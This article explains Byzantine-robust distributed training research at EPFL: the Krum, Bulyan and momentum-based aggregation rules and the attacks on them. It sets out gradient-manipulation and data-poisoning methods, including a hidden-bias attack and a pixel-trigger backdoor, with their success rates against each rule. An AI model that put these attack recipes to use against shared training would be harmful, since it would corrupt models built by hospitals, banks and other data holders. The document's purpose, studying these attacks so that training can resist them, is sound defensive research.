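# Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning at EPFL's Distributed Computing Laboratory

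## Why one bad machine can ruin shared training

Byzantine-robust machine learning is the study of how to train one model on many machines when some of them send back wrong or malicious results. It draws on the statistics of estimating an average from contaminated data, and on a much older branch of computer science that keeps systems running when parts fail. Rachid Guerraoui's Distributed Computing Laboratory at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, has worked on the problem since 2017. That year, four of its members proved that the usual way of dividing training among machines cannot withstand a single bad machine, and they proposed a replacement.

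### How machines share the work

A model can be treated as a long list of numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model does on examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and training changes the parameters to reduce the loss. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes a small step the opposite way. Calculating the gradient over a whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so practitioners estimate it from a small random sample, take a step, and repeat with a new sample. This method is called stochastic gradient descent.

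The sampling and the arithmetic are easy to divide among machines. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the standard arrangement, in which one machine, the server, holds the parameters and n others, the workers, compute. Each round runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current parameters, xₜ, to every worker.
2. Each worker draws a sample from its data, computes an estimate Vᵢ of the gradient and returns it.
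3. The server combines the n vectors into one by means of an aggregation rule F, which is ordinarily the average.
4. The server updates the model by xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where γₜ, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

Shared training lets a company split one huge dataset across a data centre, and lets hospitals or banks build a common model without moving their records off their own premises. It can also use data on phones that nobody wants to collect centrally. Averaging the workers' estimates helps because their random errors partly cancel. Pinot and Gupta (2023), in *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning*, a tutorial from the laboratory, quote the textbook result that, for a well-behaved loss function, the bound on the remaining error after T rounds with n workers shrinks in proportion to 1/(nT). Doubling the number of workers therefore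 halves this bound, provided that all of them are honest.

Suppose five workers train a model with a single parameter. Four are honest and return gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, which differ only because each worker drew different examples. Their average is 1.15, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the server would lower the parameter by 0.115, which should reduce the loss. If the fifth worker sends −10, the average of all five becomes −1.08, and the server raises the parameter by 0.108, almost as much as it should have lowered it.

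### What a Byzantine worker may do

The fifth machine is a Byzantine worker, meaning that it may send anything, through a fault or by design, and may coordinate with other Byzantine workers. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which presents the problem of unreliable computers as a story about generals who must agree on a decision even though some of them may be traitors.

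Besides malice, Pinot and Gupta list software bugs, hardware crashes and irrelevant data as causes of misbehavior, and they stress that nobody knows in advance which machines will misbehave or how. The theory still assumes an intelligent adversary, because a guarantee that holds against every possible message also holds against every accident. In the 2017 model, the Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, the vectors the honest workers are about to send, and each other's plans. Many real faults are far milder. If a worker sends nothing, the server in this model replaces the missing vector with zero. In the example, that gives an average of 0.92, a somewhat short step in the right direction.

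El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, describe an adversary that is omniscient but not omnipotent. It can read all network traffic, but it controls only its own machines and can neither impersonate an honest machine nor invent extra ones. The ban on invented machines matters because every guarantee in this field depends on how many of the workers are bad, and an attacker who could register new workers at will could raise that number as high as necessary.

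The Byzantine model covers both gradient attacks and data poisoning, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out. In a gradient attack, the worker sends a false vector directly, whether or not any data could have produced it. In data poisoning, the worker computes its gradient correctly but from corrupted data, such as photographs that someone has mislabelled on purpose. A defence that works against arbitrary vectors therefore also works against poisoned ones, but a defence against poisoning may not work against arbitrary vectors. Someone who can slip bad photographs into a hospital's archive, for example, may be unable to make the hospital's machine send −10. How realistic gradient attacks are is contested.

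### One worker controls the average

The reversal in the example did not depend on a lucky choice of numbers. Blanchard and colleagues proved a short lemma that covers averaging and all its weighted relatives. Suppose the server uses any linear combination of the vectors it receives,

F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ,

where the weights λᵢ are fixed and none of them is zero. Let U be any vector whatever. Then a single Byzantine worker can make the server's result equal to U.

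The proof takes one line. Let worker n be the Byzantine one, and let it send

Vₙ = (1/λₙ) · U − (λ₁/λₙ) · V₁ − … − (λₙ₋₁/λₙ) · Vₙ₋₁.

When the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, every honest contribution cancels and U is left.

In the example, each weight is 1/5. To turn the honest average of 1.15 into −1.15, the fifth worker needs to send 5 × (−1.15) − 4.6 = −10.35. If it sends −4.6 instead, the average is zero and training stops. The same method works for a model with billions of parameters, because the worker can solve for every entry of the vector at once. An attacker who knows the other vectors and the learning rate can also install any model x* in a single round. With U = (xₜ − x*)/γₜ, the update equation sets the new parameters to x*.

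An attacker needs to know what the honest workers sent to have that degree of control, but the crude guess of −10 was enough to do damage without that knowledge.

Adjusting the weights does not help. If the server cuts a worker's weight to a hundredth, the worker can send a vector a hundred times larger. A weight of zero would work, but, as Blanchard and colleagues note, the server would first have to identify the Byzantine worker. The defence therefore has to be a nonlinear rule that treats each vector according to how it compares with the others.

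If all honest workers returned exactly the same gradient, the server could take a majority vote, which is the solution Pinot and Gupta give for the case without sampling noise. With noise, there may be no majority. The honest values 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 are all different, so the server has to decide how much disagreement noise can explain. A value of −10 is easy to spot, but a Byzantine worker that sent 0.3 would be much harder to tell from an unlucky honest one. With many parameters, a vector can also look ordinary in each entry and still point the wrong way. The noisier the honest gradients are, the harder it is to detect Byzantine ones. Krum, the rule that the four researchers proposed in the same paper, was their attempt to choose well under these conditions.

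Fault-tolerant computing already had a general remedy for Byzantine machines, called state machine replication. Several machines carry out the same operations in the same order, so that the correct ones can mask the faulty ones. The 2017 paper explains why neither way of applying this to training works. All the machines could agree on a data sample and each repeat the whole computation on it, but then they would no longer be dividing the work. Or they could compute separately and then agree on one update, but a Byzantine machine may have proposed that update, and agreeing on it does not show that it came from real data.

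### What the guarantees take for granted

Three assumptions stand behind most of the laboratory's results, and a reader who wants to apply them should check each one.

The first condition is that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, or f < n/2, where n is the number of workers and f is the largest number that may be Byzantine. No aggregation rule can remove this condition. Suppose two of four workers report 1 and the other two report −1. Either pair could be the honest one, and a server without trusted data of its own cannot tell which. Some rules, including Krum, need a slightly larger honest majority.

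The server must also have an upper bound on f before training begins. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call it the "declared, maximal number" of Byzantine workers. The operator has to choose this number because the mathematics doesn't determine it. If it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, a rule that discards f vectors throws away honest work. An engineer may be able to make a reasonable estimate for five machines in a locked room, but a defensible number is harder to find for a million phones.

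Finally, the server must be honest. Blanchard and colleagues state this in a footnote and suggest replicating the server by classical means, and Pinot and Gupta still assumed a trusted server in 2023. This is a large assumption because a corrupt server can write anything into the model directly, without relying on the lemma.

The laboratory dropped this last assumption in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, first released in 2019 and presented at a distributed computing conference in 2020. In its design, several servers each hold a copy of the model, and training still converges when just under a third of the servers and just under a third of the workers are Byzantine, even with no limit on how long messages take to arrive. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observed that the honest servers' copies only need to stay close together. Keeping them identical would require constant agreement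 over vectors that can run to hundreds of megabytes. Instead, the servers periodically replace their parameters with the median of the copies they receive. In the experiments, the protection slowed convergence by about 32 percent compared with ordinary training software. The theoretical limit on bad workers is also stricter, a third instead of a half, and most later work on aggregation rules has gone back to the single trusted server.

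### The laboratory

Guerraoui came to this subject from fault tolerance. He has been a professor at EPFL since 1999 and directs a group that Academia Europaea puts at between 10 and 20 doctoral students, postdocs and interns. Besides machine learning, the laboratory works on cryptocurrencies and very fast data-centre networks. Guerraoui published work on Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols in 2010, well before Krum, and EcoCloud, an EPFL research centre, traced the machine learning project to those earlier studies of Byzantine behaviour. The results reflect this background, as they typically assume a worst-case adversary and then establish what an algorithm can guarantee against it.

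Peva Blanchard, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Julien Stainer wrote the 2017 paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, which appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They are also the inventors on a patent filing for the method, *Byzantine tolerant gradient descent for distributed machine learning with adversaries*. EPFL lists the filing as a patent, but the two documents in its record, an international one from June 2019 and an American one from December 2020, are published applications, not grants.

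Sébastien Rouault and Lê Nguyên Hoang joined the work in the following years, and both helped write the paper that removed the need for a trusted server. Later, Sadegh Farhadkhani, Nirupam Gupta, Rafael Pinot, Youssef Allouah and John Stephan did much of the work on the general theory with Guerraoui. Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot set out that theory in a 2024 textbook, *Robust Machine Learning*.

Many of these people have since left Lausanne. El Mhamdi, who finished his doctorate in 2020, is a professor at École Polytechnique near Paris and works on AI safety and training language models. Hoang has been an assistant professor at Télécom Paris since 2026 and co-founded Tournesol, a non-profit project that builds recommendation systems. Pinot holds a junior professorship in mathematics at Sorbonne Université. Rouault co-founded the software company Calicarpa in 2023 and is its chief technology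 officer, according to Swiss Cyber Storm, a security conference. Allouah, Farhadkhani and Stephan finished their doctorates in 2025, and Allouah is now a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford University.

A second EPFL group works on the same problem, and outsiders easily confuse the two. Martin Jaggi leads the Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory, whose background is in optimization rather than fault tolerance. Its main method, as described by EPFL's Center for Digital Trust in *Byzantine Robust Optimizer*, combines iterative clipping of the received vectors with momentum, a running average that each worker keeps of its own past gradients. Jaggi's group presented this as a fix for "severe flaws" in existing algorithms. The two laboratories compete on robustness, but their members have also worked together. Guerraoui's EPFL publication list includes a 2024 paper on privacy in decentralized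 learning that he wrote with Allouah and Jaggi.

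## Krum, the first rule with a proof, and the attacks on it

Since a weighted average is unreliable, the server could instead output the vector closest to all the others, meaning the one with the smallest total squared distance to them. This is always the vector nearest to the average. In the running example, the fifth worker's −10 pulls the average down to −1.08. The nearest of the five values is 0.9, so the server still takes a reasonable step.

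Blanchard and colleagues showed that two Byzantine workers can defeat this rule. One sends an extreme vector, which moves the average, and the other sends the new average. If a sixth worker joins the example and sends −1.08, the average of all six values is still −1.08. The sixth worker's value equals the average, so the server chooses it. The first colluder could have moved the result anywhere by sending a value other than −10.

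The server could also search for the n − f vectors that lie closest together and average them. This resists colluders, but the server has to check every possible group of that size. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, calculated that with 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, a machine checking a billion groups a second would need more than five months for a single update.

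### How Krum chooses

Krum, which takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire, avoids the search by comparing each vector only with its near neighbors:

1. For each vector Vᵢ, the server finds the n − f − 2 other vectors nearest to it.
2. It computes the score s(i), the sum of the squared distances ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² to those neighbors.
3. It outputs the vector with the lowest score.

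With n = 5 and f = 1, each value has two neighbors.

| Value sent | Two nearest values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 and 0.9 (1.5 is equally near) | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 and 1.0 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 |
| −10 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 118.81 + 121 = 239.81 |

Krum picks 1.0. The value −10 is not among the nearest neighbors of any other value, so it cannot help another malicious gradient get selected. The result is 0.15 below the honest average of 1.15 because Krum discards the other three honest gradients along with the malicious one.

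MultiKrum computes the same scores as Krum but averages the m lowest-scoring vectors, so it discards fewer of them. Setting m = 1 gives Krum, and m = n gives the ordinary average. In the example, m = 4 keeps all the honest values and recovers their average, 1.15, exactly.

Computing all the distances and sorting them takes time of order n²(d + log n), where d is the number of parameters. Averaging takes only about nd operations, but Krum's running time also grows in proportion to d, which matters when d is in the billions.

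### The guarantee and its price

Blanchard and colleagues argued that Krum was the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed stochastic gradient descent. Some earlier work had proofs too, but for models with a single parameter or for a finite set of possible states.

Their criterion, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, has two parts. Let g be the true gradient, G an honest worker's estimate of it, and F the server's output when up to f workers are Byzantine. For some angle α of less than 90 degrees, the rule must satisfy:

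- ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0. The output must on average point in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, so that the step goes downhill.
- For r = 2, 3 and 4, a linear combination of products of the honest moments E‖G‖^k, with exponents adding up to r, must bound E‖F‖^r from above. This keeps an attacker from making the output wildly variable while leaving its average intact.

Krum meets both conditions if n > 2f + 2 and the honest gradients are not too noisy. The difficult case in the proof is when Krum selects a Byzantine vector, whose score must then be no higher than any honest worker's. An honest worker's score might include distances to Byzantine neighbors, which the attacker controls, but counting only the n − f − 2 nearest neighbors limits how large those distances can be. Each score leaves out f + 1 of the other vectors. At most f of those can be Byzantine, so at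 least one is honest, and it is at least as far away as any neighbor. Distances between honest vectors therefore bound every term in an honest worker's score, and so also bound the selected vector's score. The selected vector has at least n − 2f − 2 honest neighbors. Since n > 2f + 2, that number is at least one, so the bound on its score also limits its distance from an honest vector.

The noise requirement is much harder to meet. Let σ be the standard deviation of an honest gradient in a typical coordinate, meaning one parameter's entry in the vector. The theorem requires

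Krum's proof of Byzantine resilience requires that ‖g‖ > η(n, f) · √d · σ, where η² = 2 · [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)]. Here g is the true gradient, d is its dimension, n is the number of workers, f is the number of Byzantine workers tolerated, and dσ² is the total variance of a correct worker's gradient estimate.

For 20 workers, of which 4 may be Byzantine, η is about 9.55. With a million parameters, √d is 1,000, so the gradient's norm must exceed about 9,550 times the noise in one coordinate. This means the true gradient must be almost ten times as long as the typical error in one worker's estimate of it. Workers can reduce the noise by using larger mini-batches, but halving it takes four times as many examples. Adding workers makes the condition stricter, since η grows like √n when f stays fixed and like n when f is a fixed share of the workers.

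In the running example, if the true gradient is 1.15 and the noise is the honest values' sample standard deviation of 0.26, the gradient only just exceeds the threshold of about 1.12. The theorem then guarantees only that the expected step is at least about 2 percent of the correct length. Krum usually does far better than this worst-case bound.

No sample size satisfies the condition everywhere, because the gradient shrinks to zero as training approaches a minimum. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem as a guarantee that the model reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", with a gradient norm of at most η√dσ. Inside that region, attackers can exploit the noise to steer the model.

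### The first experiments and their reviewers

The March 2017 preprint contained no experiments, but the version published at NeurIPS that December did, and the patent filing by Blanchard and colleagues describes them. In the first experiment, 20 workers trained a small neural network to recognize spam, and each honest worker estimated the gradient from just three emails. The Byzantine workers, a third of the total, sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200. Averaging failed to converge, while Krum learned about as well as it did with no attackers. When all the workers were honest, averaging learned faster than Krum.

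The second experiment used a stronger attack, in which 45 percent of the workers were Byzantine. They computed an accurate gradient from the whole dataset, reversed it and scaled it up. The tasks were spam filtering and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With mini-batches of at least 20 examples, Krum under this attack was as accurate after 500 rounds as averaging was without an attack. If these runs also used 20 workers, nine were Byzantine, one more than the theorem allows. In another spam-filtering test, with a third of the workers Byzantine, MultiKrum with m = n − f matched averaging without an attack.

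The false vectors in both attacks lie far from the honest ones, so a distance-based rule is good at detecting them.

NeurIPS published three reviews of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues, and all three reviewers raised the loss of performance or the choice of tests. One pointed out that the datasets, of 4,601 emails and 60,000 digits, were small enough for a single machine to handle. The same reviewer objected that 500 rounds was an early stage of training, and that setting m to n − f assumed the operator knew the number of attackers.

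The harshest reviewer wrote that Krum "severely undermines the model accuracy if there is no attack" and could not think of an application in which anyone would want it. The reviewer concluded that Krum was useful only if at least a third of the machines were Byzantine, and kept a negative vote after reading the rebuttal. That conclusion goes too far, because the figure behind it compared only 0 and 33 percent Byzantine machines, and the lemma on linear combinations shows that one malicious worker is enough to ruin an average. But the reviewer was right that the paper had not identified a real system that needed this protection.

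### AggregaThor's reply

In 2019 the laboratory answered part of this criticism with *AGGREGATHOR*, a working system that added MultiKrum to TensorFlow, a common software package for training neural networks. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues measured how the system affected training time and accuracy when nobody attacks. Nineteen workers trained a network of 1.75 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, with f set to 4. Ordinary TensorFlow took 3 minutes and 9 seconds to reach half of its final accuracy, and MultiKrum took 19 percent longer. AGGREGATHOR was 7 percent slower than TensorFlow even with plain averaging, so the robust rule accounts for only part of the delay. The final accuracy was the same.

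The team also found and patched a vulnerability in TensorFlow that no aggregation rule could protect against. TensorFlow let any machine in a cluster run operations on any other, so a Byzantine worker could overwrite the model's parameters.

Robustness also helped when there was no attacker. Because MultiKrum tolerates some corrupted gradients, up to f workers could send theirs over a fast connection that does not resend lost data. On a network that dropped 10 percent of its packets, this system reached 30 percent accuracy more than six times faster than ordinary TensorFlow.

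The paper's *Supplementary proofs* extended the guarantee to MultiKrum, for any m up to n − f − 2 according to Damaskinos and colleagues. That is two fewer vectors than the 2017 experiments had averaged. (A later paper on a different notion of robustness, by Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, describes its own proof for MultiKrum as the first.)

AggregaThor was a good answer to the complaint about accuracy but only a partial answer to the one about scale, since CIFAR-10 has no more images than MNIST. The operator still had to choose f, the number of malicious machines. *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* shows that the version in Flower, a framework for training across separate data holders, also takes this number as an input.

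### Bulyan and the single bad coordinate

By then the laboratory had already found a serious weakness in its own rule. Two vectors can be the same distance apart whether they differ slightly in every coordinate or enormously in one. Honest gradients differ a little in every coordinate, and over a million coordinates those differences add up to a distance about 1,000 times as large as the typical difference in a single coordinate. An attacker can therefore copy the honest average, change one coordinate by that whole distance, and still be about as close to the honest gradients as they are to each other.

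El Mhamdi and colleagues turned this into an attack in the 2018 paper. Every Byzantine worker sends the same vector, the honest average plus the largest change to one coordinate that the rule will still accept. Sending identical copies helps because the zero distance between them lowers their Krum scores. On MNIST, with 30 honest and 27 Byzantine workers, the attack stopped after 50 rounds, but the model trained with Krum had not recovered 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, with 21 honest and 18 Byzantine workers and an attack that never stopped, Krum lost 33 percent of its accuracy.

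The attack does not contradict the convergence proof, which guarantees only that training reaches a flat region of the loss. A neural network's loss has many such regions, some of which correspond to useless models, and Krum converged to one of these. The result also depended on the learning rate. In a test on MNIST with only 9 Byzantine workers out of 39, Krum failed at a learning rate of 1 but withstood the attack at 0.2, although it then learned more slowly than necessary.

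The paper's remedy was Bulyan, which takes its name from a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. It works in two stages:

1. The server runs Krum, or another resilient rule, and moves the chosen vector into a selection set. It repeats this on the remaining vectors until the set holds n − 2f of them.
2. For each coordinate separately, the server finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

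The second stage stops an attacker from hiding a huge value in one coordinate, since the median of that coordinate lies among honest values. This requires an honest majority inside the selection set, and Krum needs at least 2f + 3 vectors each time it runs. Bulyan therefore requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the workers may be Byzantine. Tolerating even one Byzantine worker takes seven machines, and the running example has only five.

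In return, Bulyan keeps each coordinate of its output close to that of any honest gradient, with an expected difference at most on the order of the ordinary noise in that coordinate. With 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers, the single-coordinate attack had no visible effect on Bulyan, which was as accurate as averaging over the honest workers alone. Without attackers, mini-batches of 24 images on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10 were enough to keep its slowdown small. Bulyan was slower than MultiKrum in AggregaThor, where it took 43 percent longer than TensorFlow to reach half of the final accuracy. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) then designed a faster variant, Multi-Bulyan, whose speed relative to averaging is (n − f)/n.

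### A bias the size of the noise

Bulyan's guarantee limits an attacker to deviations about as large as the noise in honest gradients. An attacker can still do harm within that limit by pushing the same way in every coordinate and every round. These deviations add up, while honest noise points in random directions and partly cancels over time.

Suppose the fifth worker in the running example sends 0.92 instead of −10. Its two nearest values are 0.9 and 1.0, so its score is 0.0004 + 0.0064 = 0.0068. The next lowest score is 0.0104, for 0.9, so Krum selects 0.92, which is 0.23 below the honest average. The ordinary average of the five values is 1.104, which is only 0.046 too low, so Krum's error under this attack is five times that of averaging with no defence.

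The attacker can add even more bias when the model has many parameters. The expected squared distance between two honest vectors is 2dσ², because both contain noise. A false vector with no noise, equal to the true gradient plus a bias of z standard deviations in every coordinate, has an expected squared distance of (1 + z²)dσ² from an honest vector. When z is below 1, the false vector is on average closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other, so Krum tends to select it. The attacker can use a larger bias by sending several identical copies.

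Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built such an attack at Bar-Ilan University. The corrupted workers first calculate what they would have sent if they were honest. They estimate the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate from these results, so they don't need to see anyone else's data. They all then send the mean plus z standard deviations. To choose z, the attacker works out how many honest workers must lie beyond the false value for it to become the median. With 24 corrupted workers out of 50, two are enough, and a table of the normal distribution gives z = 1.75.

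The attack by Baruch and colleagues used only means and standard deviations, so it took far less computation than the laboratory had expected. Damaskinos and colleagues had assumed that an attacker would have to solve a large regression problem to find a damaging vector able to pass MultiKrum. They estimated that this could take 10²⁰ operations per step for 100 workers and a billion parameters, and suggested that MultiKrum would therefore be sufficient against opponents with about as much computing power as the server.

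They tested the attack with 51 workers and the same network designs as the Bulyan paper. Their workers returned updated parameters instead of gradients, but the aggregation rules were the same. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 59.6 percent accuracy without an attack. The first column of results below shows the share of that accuracy lost when about 20 percent of the workers were corrupted and z was 1.

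The second column comes from a separate experiment in which 12 corrupted workers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a chosen signal sets off. The signal was a bright 5 × 5 pixel square in the corner of an image, and it was meant to make the model assign any image containing it to one particular class.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy lost | Marked images sent to the attacker's class |
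|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean (Bulyan's second stage alone) | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

Krum did worst because it can use a single false vector as the whole update. It lost a third of its accuracy even with only 5 percent of the workers corrupted. Bulyan did worse than its second stage alone because its first stage raised the proportion of false vectors. If 12 of the 51 vectors are false and Krum selects them all, they make up 12 of the 27 that reach the second stage.

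The ordinary average performed best because the honest majority diluted the bias. Baruch and colleagues did not recommend it, since one worker sending an extreme vector would ruin the average. An attacker could use one corrupted machine for this and the rest for the subtle attack. In another run on MNIST, with a larger bias, the backdoor worked on every marked image even with averaging.

These results are consistent with the 2017 theorem, but they show that it covered little of real training. A bias of one standard deviation in every coordinate has length √dσ. If Krum's noise condition held for 20 workers with f = 4, this bias would be about a tenth of the gradient's length, too little to reverse a step. The attack could do so much harm because the honest workers' gradients varied far more than the theorem permits. The damage was greater on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, where the task is easier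 and the gradients vary less.

In another 2019 attack paper, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta broke Krum and the coordinate-wise median by manipulating the inner product between the server's output and the true gradient. The first condition of (α, f)-resilience requires this inner product to be positive. Research after 2019 turned to reducing the honest workers' noise, mainly through momentum, so that malicious updates would be harder to disguise as honest ones.

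## A general theory of robust training, and the book that teaches it

### Momentum leaves less room to hide

Momentum, a running average each worker keeps of its gradients, makes the workers' messages less noisy without extra gradient computations. In 2021, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault reported experiments in which it helped some aggregation rules withstand both of the 2019 attacks, but they had no theorem. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022). In their framework, RESAM, the workers send momentums and the server combines them with a robust rule.

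In round t, honest worker i computes a gradient gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ and sends

mₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ = β · mₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾ + (1 − β) · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾,

starting from m₀⁽ⁱ⁾ = 0. The number β, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much the past counts. With β = 0 the worker sends its plain gradient, and with β = 0.99 the average stretches over roughly the last hundred rounds.

If the true gradient stayed constant, the standard deviation of a momentum would settle at √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) times that of a single gradient, which is about a fourteenth for β = 0.99. The hidden-bias attack sets its bias as a multiple of the standard deviation, so the bias it can get past the server shrinks by the same factor. In the running example, momentum would reduce the standard deviation of the honest values from 0.26 to about 0.02, and a false value of 0.92 would then stand out.

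However, the true gradient changes as the parameters change every round, so old gradients go out of date. Raising β draws the honest workers closer to each other but makes their average lag further behind the true gradient. Farhadkhani and colleagues balance the two effects by setting β = √(1 − 24γL), where γ is the learning rate and L limits how fast the gradient can change as the parameters move. Smaller steps keep old gradients accurate for longer, so β can be closer to 1.

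Their theorem covers any rule with a finite resilience coefficient λ. This means that the distance between the rule's output and the honest average is never more than λ times the largest distance between two honest vectors. After T rounds, the expected squared norm of the true gradient, at a model picked at random from the run, is at most of order

√( (σ²/T) · (1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f)) ),

where σ² now stands for the variance of a whole gradient. This bound goes to zero as T grows, for any f below n/2. Unlike the 2017 theorem for Krum, this one sets no limit on the noise relative to the gradient. It needs only a smooth loss and unbiased gradients with bounded variance, which are standard assumptions for training without attackers.

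The bound also scales differently across rules. When very few workers are Byzantine, quadrupling the number of workers halves the bound for rules that average many vectors, such as the trimmed mean, but doubles it for a variant of Krum, which returns a single vector and so does not benefit from the extra honest vectors.

Jaggi's group had already published a proof for its combination of clipping and momentum. According to Farhadkhani and colleagues, that proof applied only if the operator knew the variance of the gradients and no more than about 10 percent of the workers were Byzantine.

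They tested RESAM in 1,512 experiments, each run five times, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The experiments covered eight aggregation rules, six values of β and four attacks, including the two from 2019. With five Byzantine workers, out of 15 on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10, every rule that met their criterion came close to the accuracy of an unattacked run when β was 0.99. When β was 0, the hidden-bias attack seriously reduced the same rules' accuracy. Momentum alone was not enough. A rule that discards the longest vectors, which does not meet the criterion, failed equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum.

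Farhadkhani and colleagues concluded that the combination is "critical", which is slightly too strong, because clipping did well in some tests at β = 0.9 even though they could not show that it meets their criterion. At β = 0.99, clipping did much worse against workers that trained on false labels.

### What differences in data cost

All of this assumes that honest workers draw their examples from the same source. Hospitals do not, since one may treat mostly children and another mostly cancer patients. Their correct gradients differ permanently, and momentum cannot average that difference away. A server may then mistake an honest hospital with unusual patients for an attacker, or an attacker for such a hospital.

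Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure heterogeneity with a number G. At any setting of the parameters θ, each honest worker i has an exact gradient ∇Lᵢ(θ), computed on all its data, and the average of these over the set H of honest workers is ∇L_H(θ). G is a number for which

(1/|H|) · Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G²

holds at every θ. If all honest workers hold the same data, G can be zero.

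They measure the quality of an aggregation rule F with the robustness coefficient κ. The rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them with average x̄_S,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖².

The squared error must thus be at most κ times the variance of the honest vectors. This must hold for every possible group because the server cannot identify the honest one. In the running example, the honest variance is 0.0525. When the fifth worker sends 0.92, Krum's output is 0.23 away from the honest average, and 0.23² is 1.01 times that variance, so Krum's κ for five workers must be at least 1.01. The ordinary average has no finite κ because one worker can make the average's error arbitrarily large.

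No rule can bring κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose four workers send 0 and a fifth sends 1. If the fifth is Byzantine, the honest workers' variance is zero, so the rule has to return exactly their average, 0. But the fifth could be honest and one of the others Byzantine. The honest average is then 0.25 and the variance 0.1875, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625. This is a third of the variance, and f/(n − 2f) is also a third when n = 5 and f = 1.

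Allouah and colleagues then prove how κ and G together limit training. When workers compute exact gradients and the learning rate is 1/L, the server can find a model θ̂ after T rounds with

‖∇L_H(θ̂)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4LΔ/T,

where Δ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible one. More rounds shrink the second term to nothing but leave 4κG² as it is. (With momentum and random samples of data, a similar bound holds on average, with 36 in place of the first 4.)

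Some lasting error is unavoidable because a Byzantine worker can send exactly what an honest worker with unusual data would send, and the server cannot tell the two apart, however much it computes. Allouah and colleagues credit Jaggi's group with showing that no method that works for all smooth losses with heterogeneity G can guarantee a squared gradient norm below order (f/n)G².

A rule is therefore as good as possible, up to a constant factor, if its κ shrinks in proportion to f/n. The trimmed mean, which drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest, achieves this when f is clearly below n/2. Krum's κ remains about 1 or more even with one Byzantine worker in a thousand, because Krum returns one worker's vector when the target is the average of the 999 honest workers' vectors.

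### Mixing each vector with its neighbors

As a remedy, Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest neighbor mixing (NNM), a step before aggregation. The server replaces each vector it receives with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, including the vector itself, and then applies Krum or another robust rule to the averages.

With five workers and f = 1, mixing replaces each value with the average of the four values nearest to it, itself included. When the fifth worker sends −10, the four nearest to each honest value are the honest values, so all four become 1.15. The value −10 becomes the average of −10, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, which is −1.725. Four of the five values are now identical, so Krum returns 1.15, the honest average. Without mixing it returned 1.0.

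The subtler value of 0.92 still does some harm. The values 0.9, 0.92 and 1.0 all have the same four nearest values, 0.9, 0.92, 1.0 and 1.2, so all three become 1.005. Krum picks 1.005, and its error falls from 0.23 to 0.145. The ordinary average has an error of only 0.046, so against this one attack it still does better than either defence.

Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing first gives a rule with coefficient κ a new coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1). For any rule whose κ stays bounded, this bound is of order f/n, the best possible. Because of the constant 8, however, the lemma proves an improvement for Krum only when fewer than about a tenth of the workers are Byzantine. With 10 Byzantine workers out of 1,000, it lowers the best proven upper bound on Krum's coefficient from 5.89 to 0.56. With 4 out of 20, it gives 2(κ + 1), which is worse than κ.

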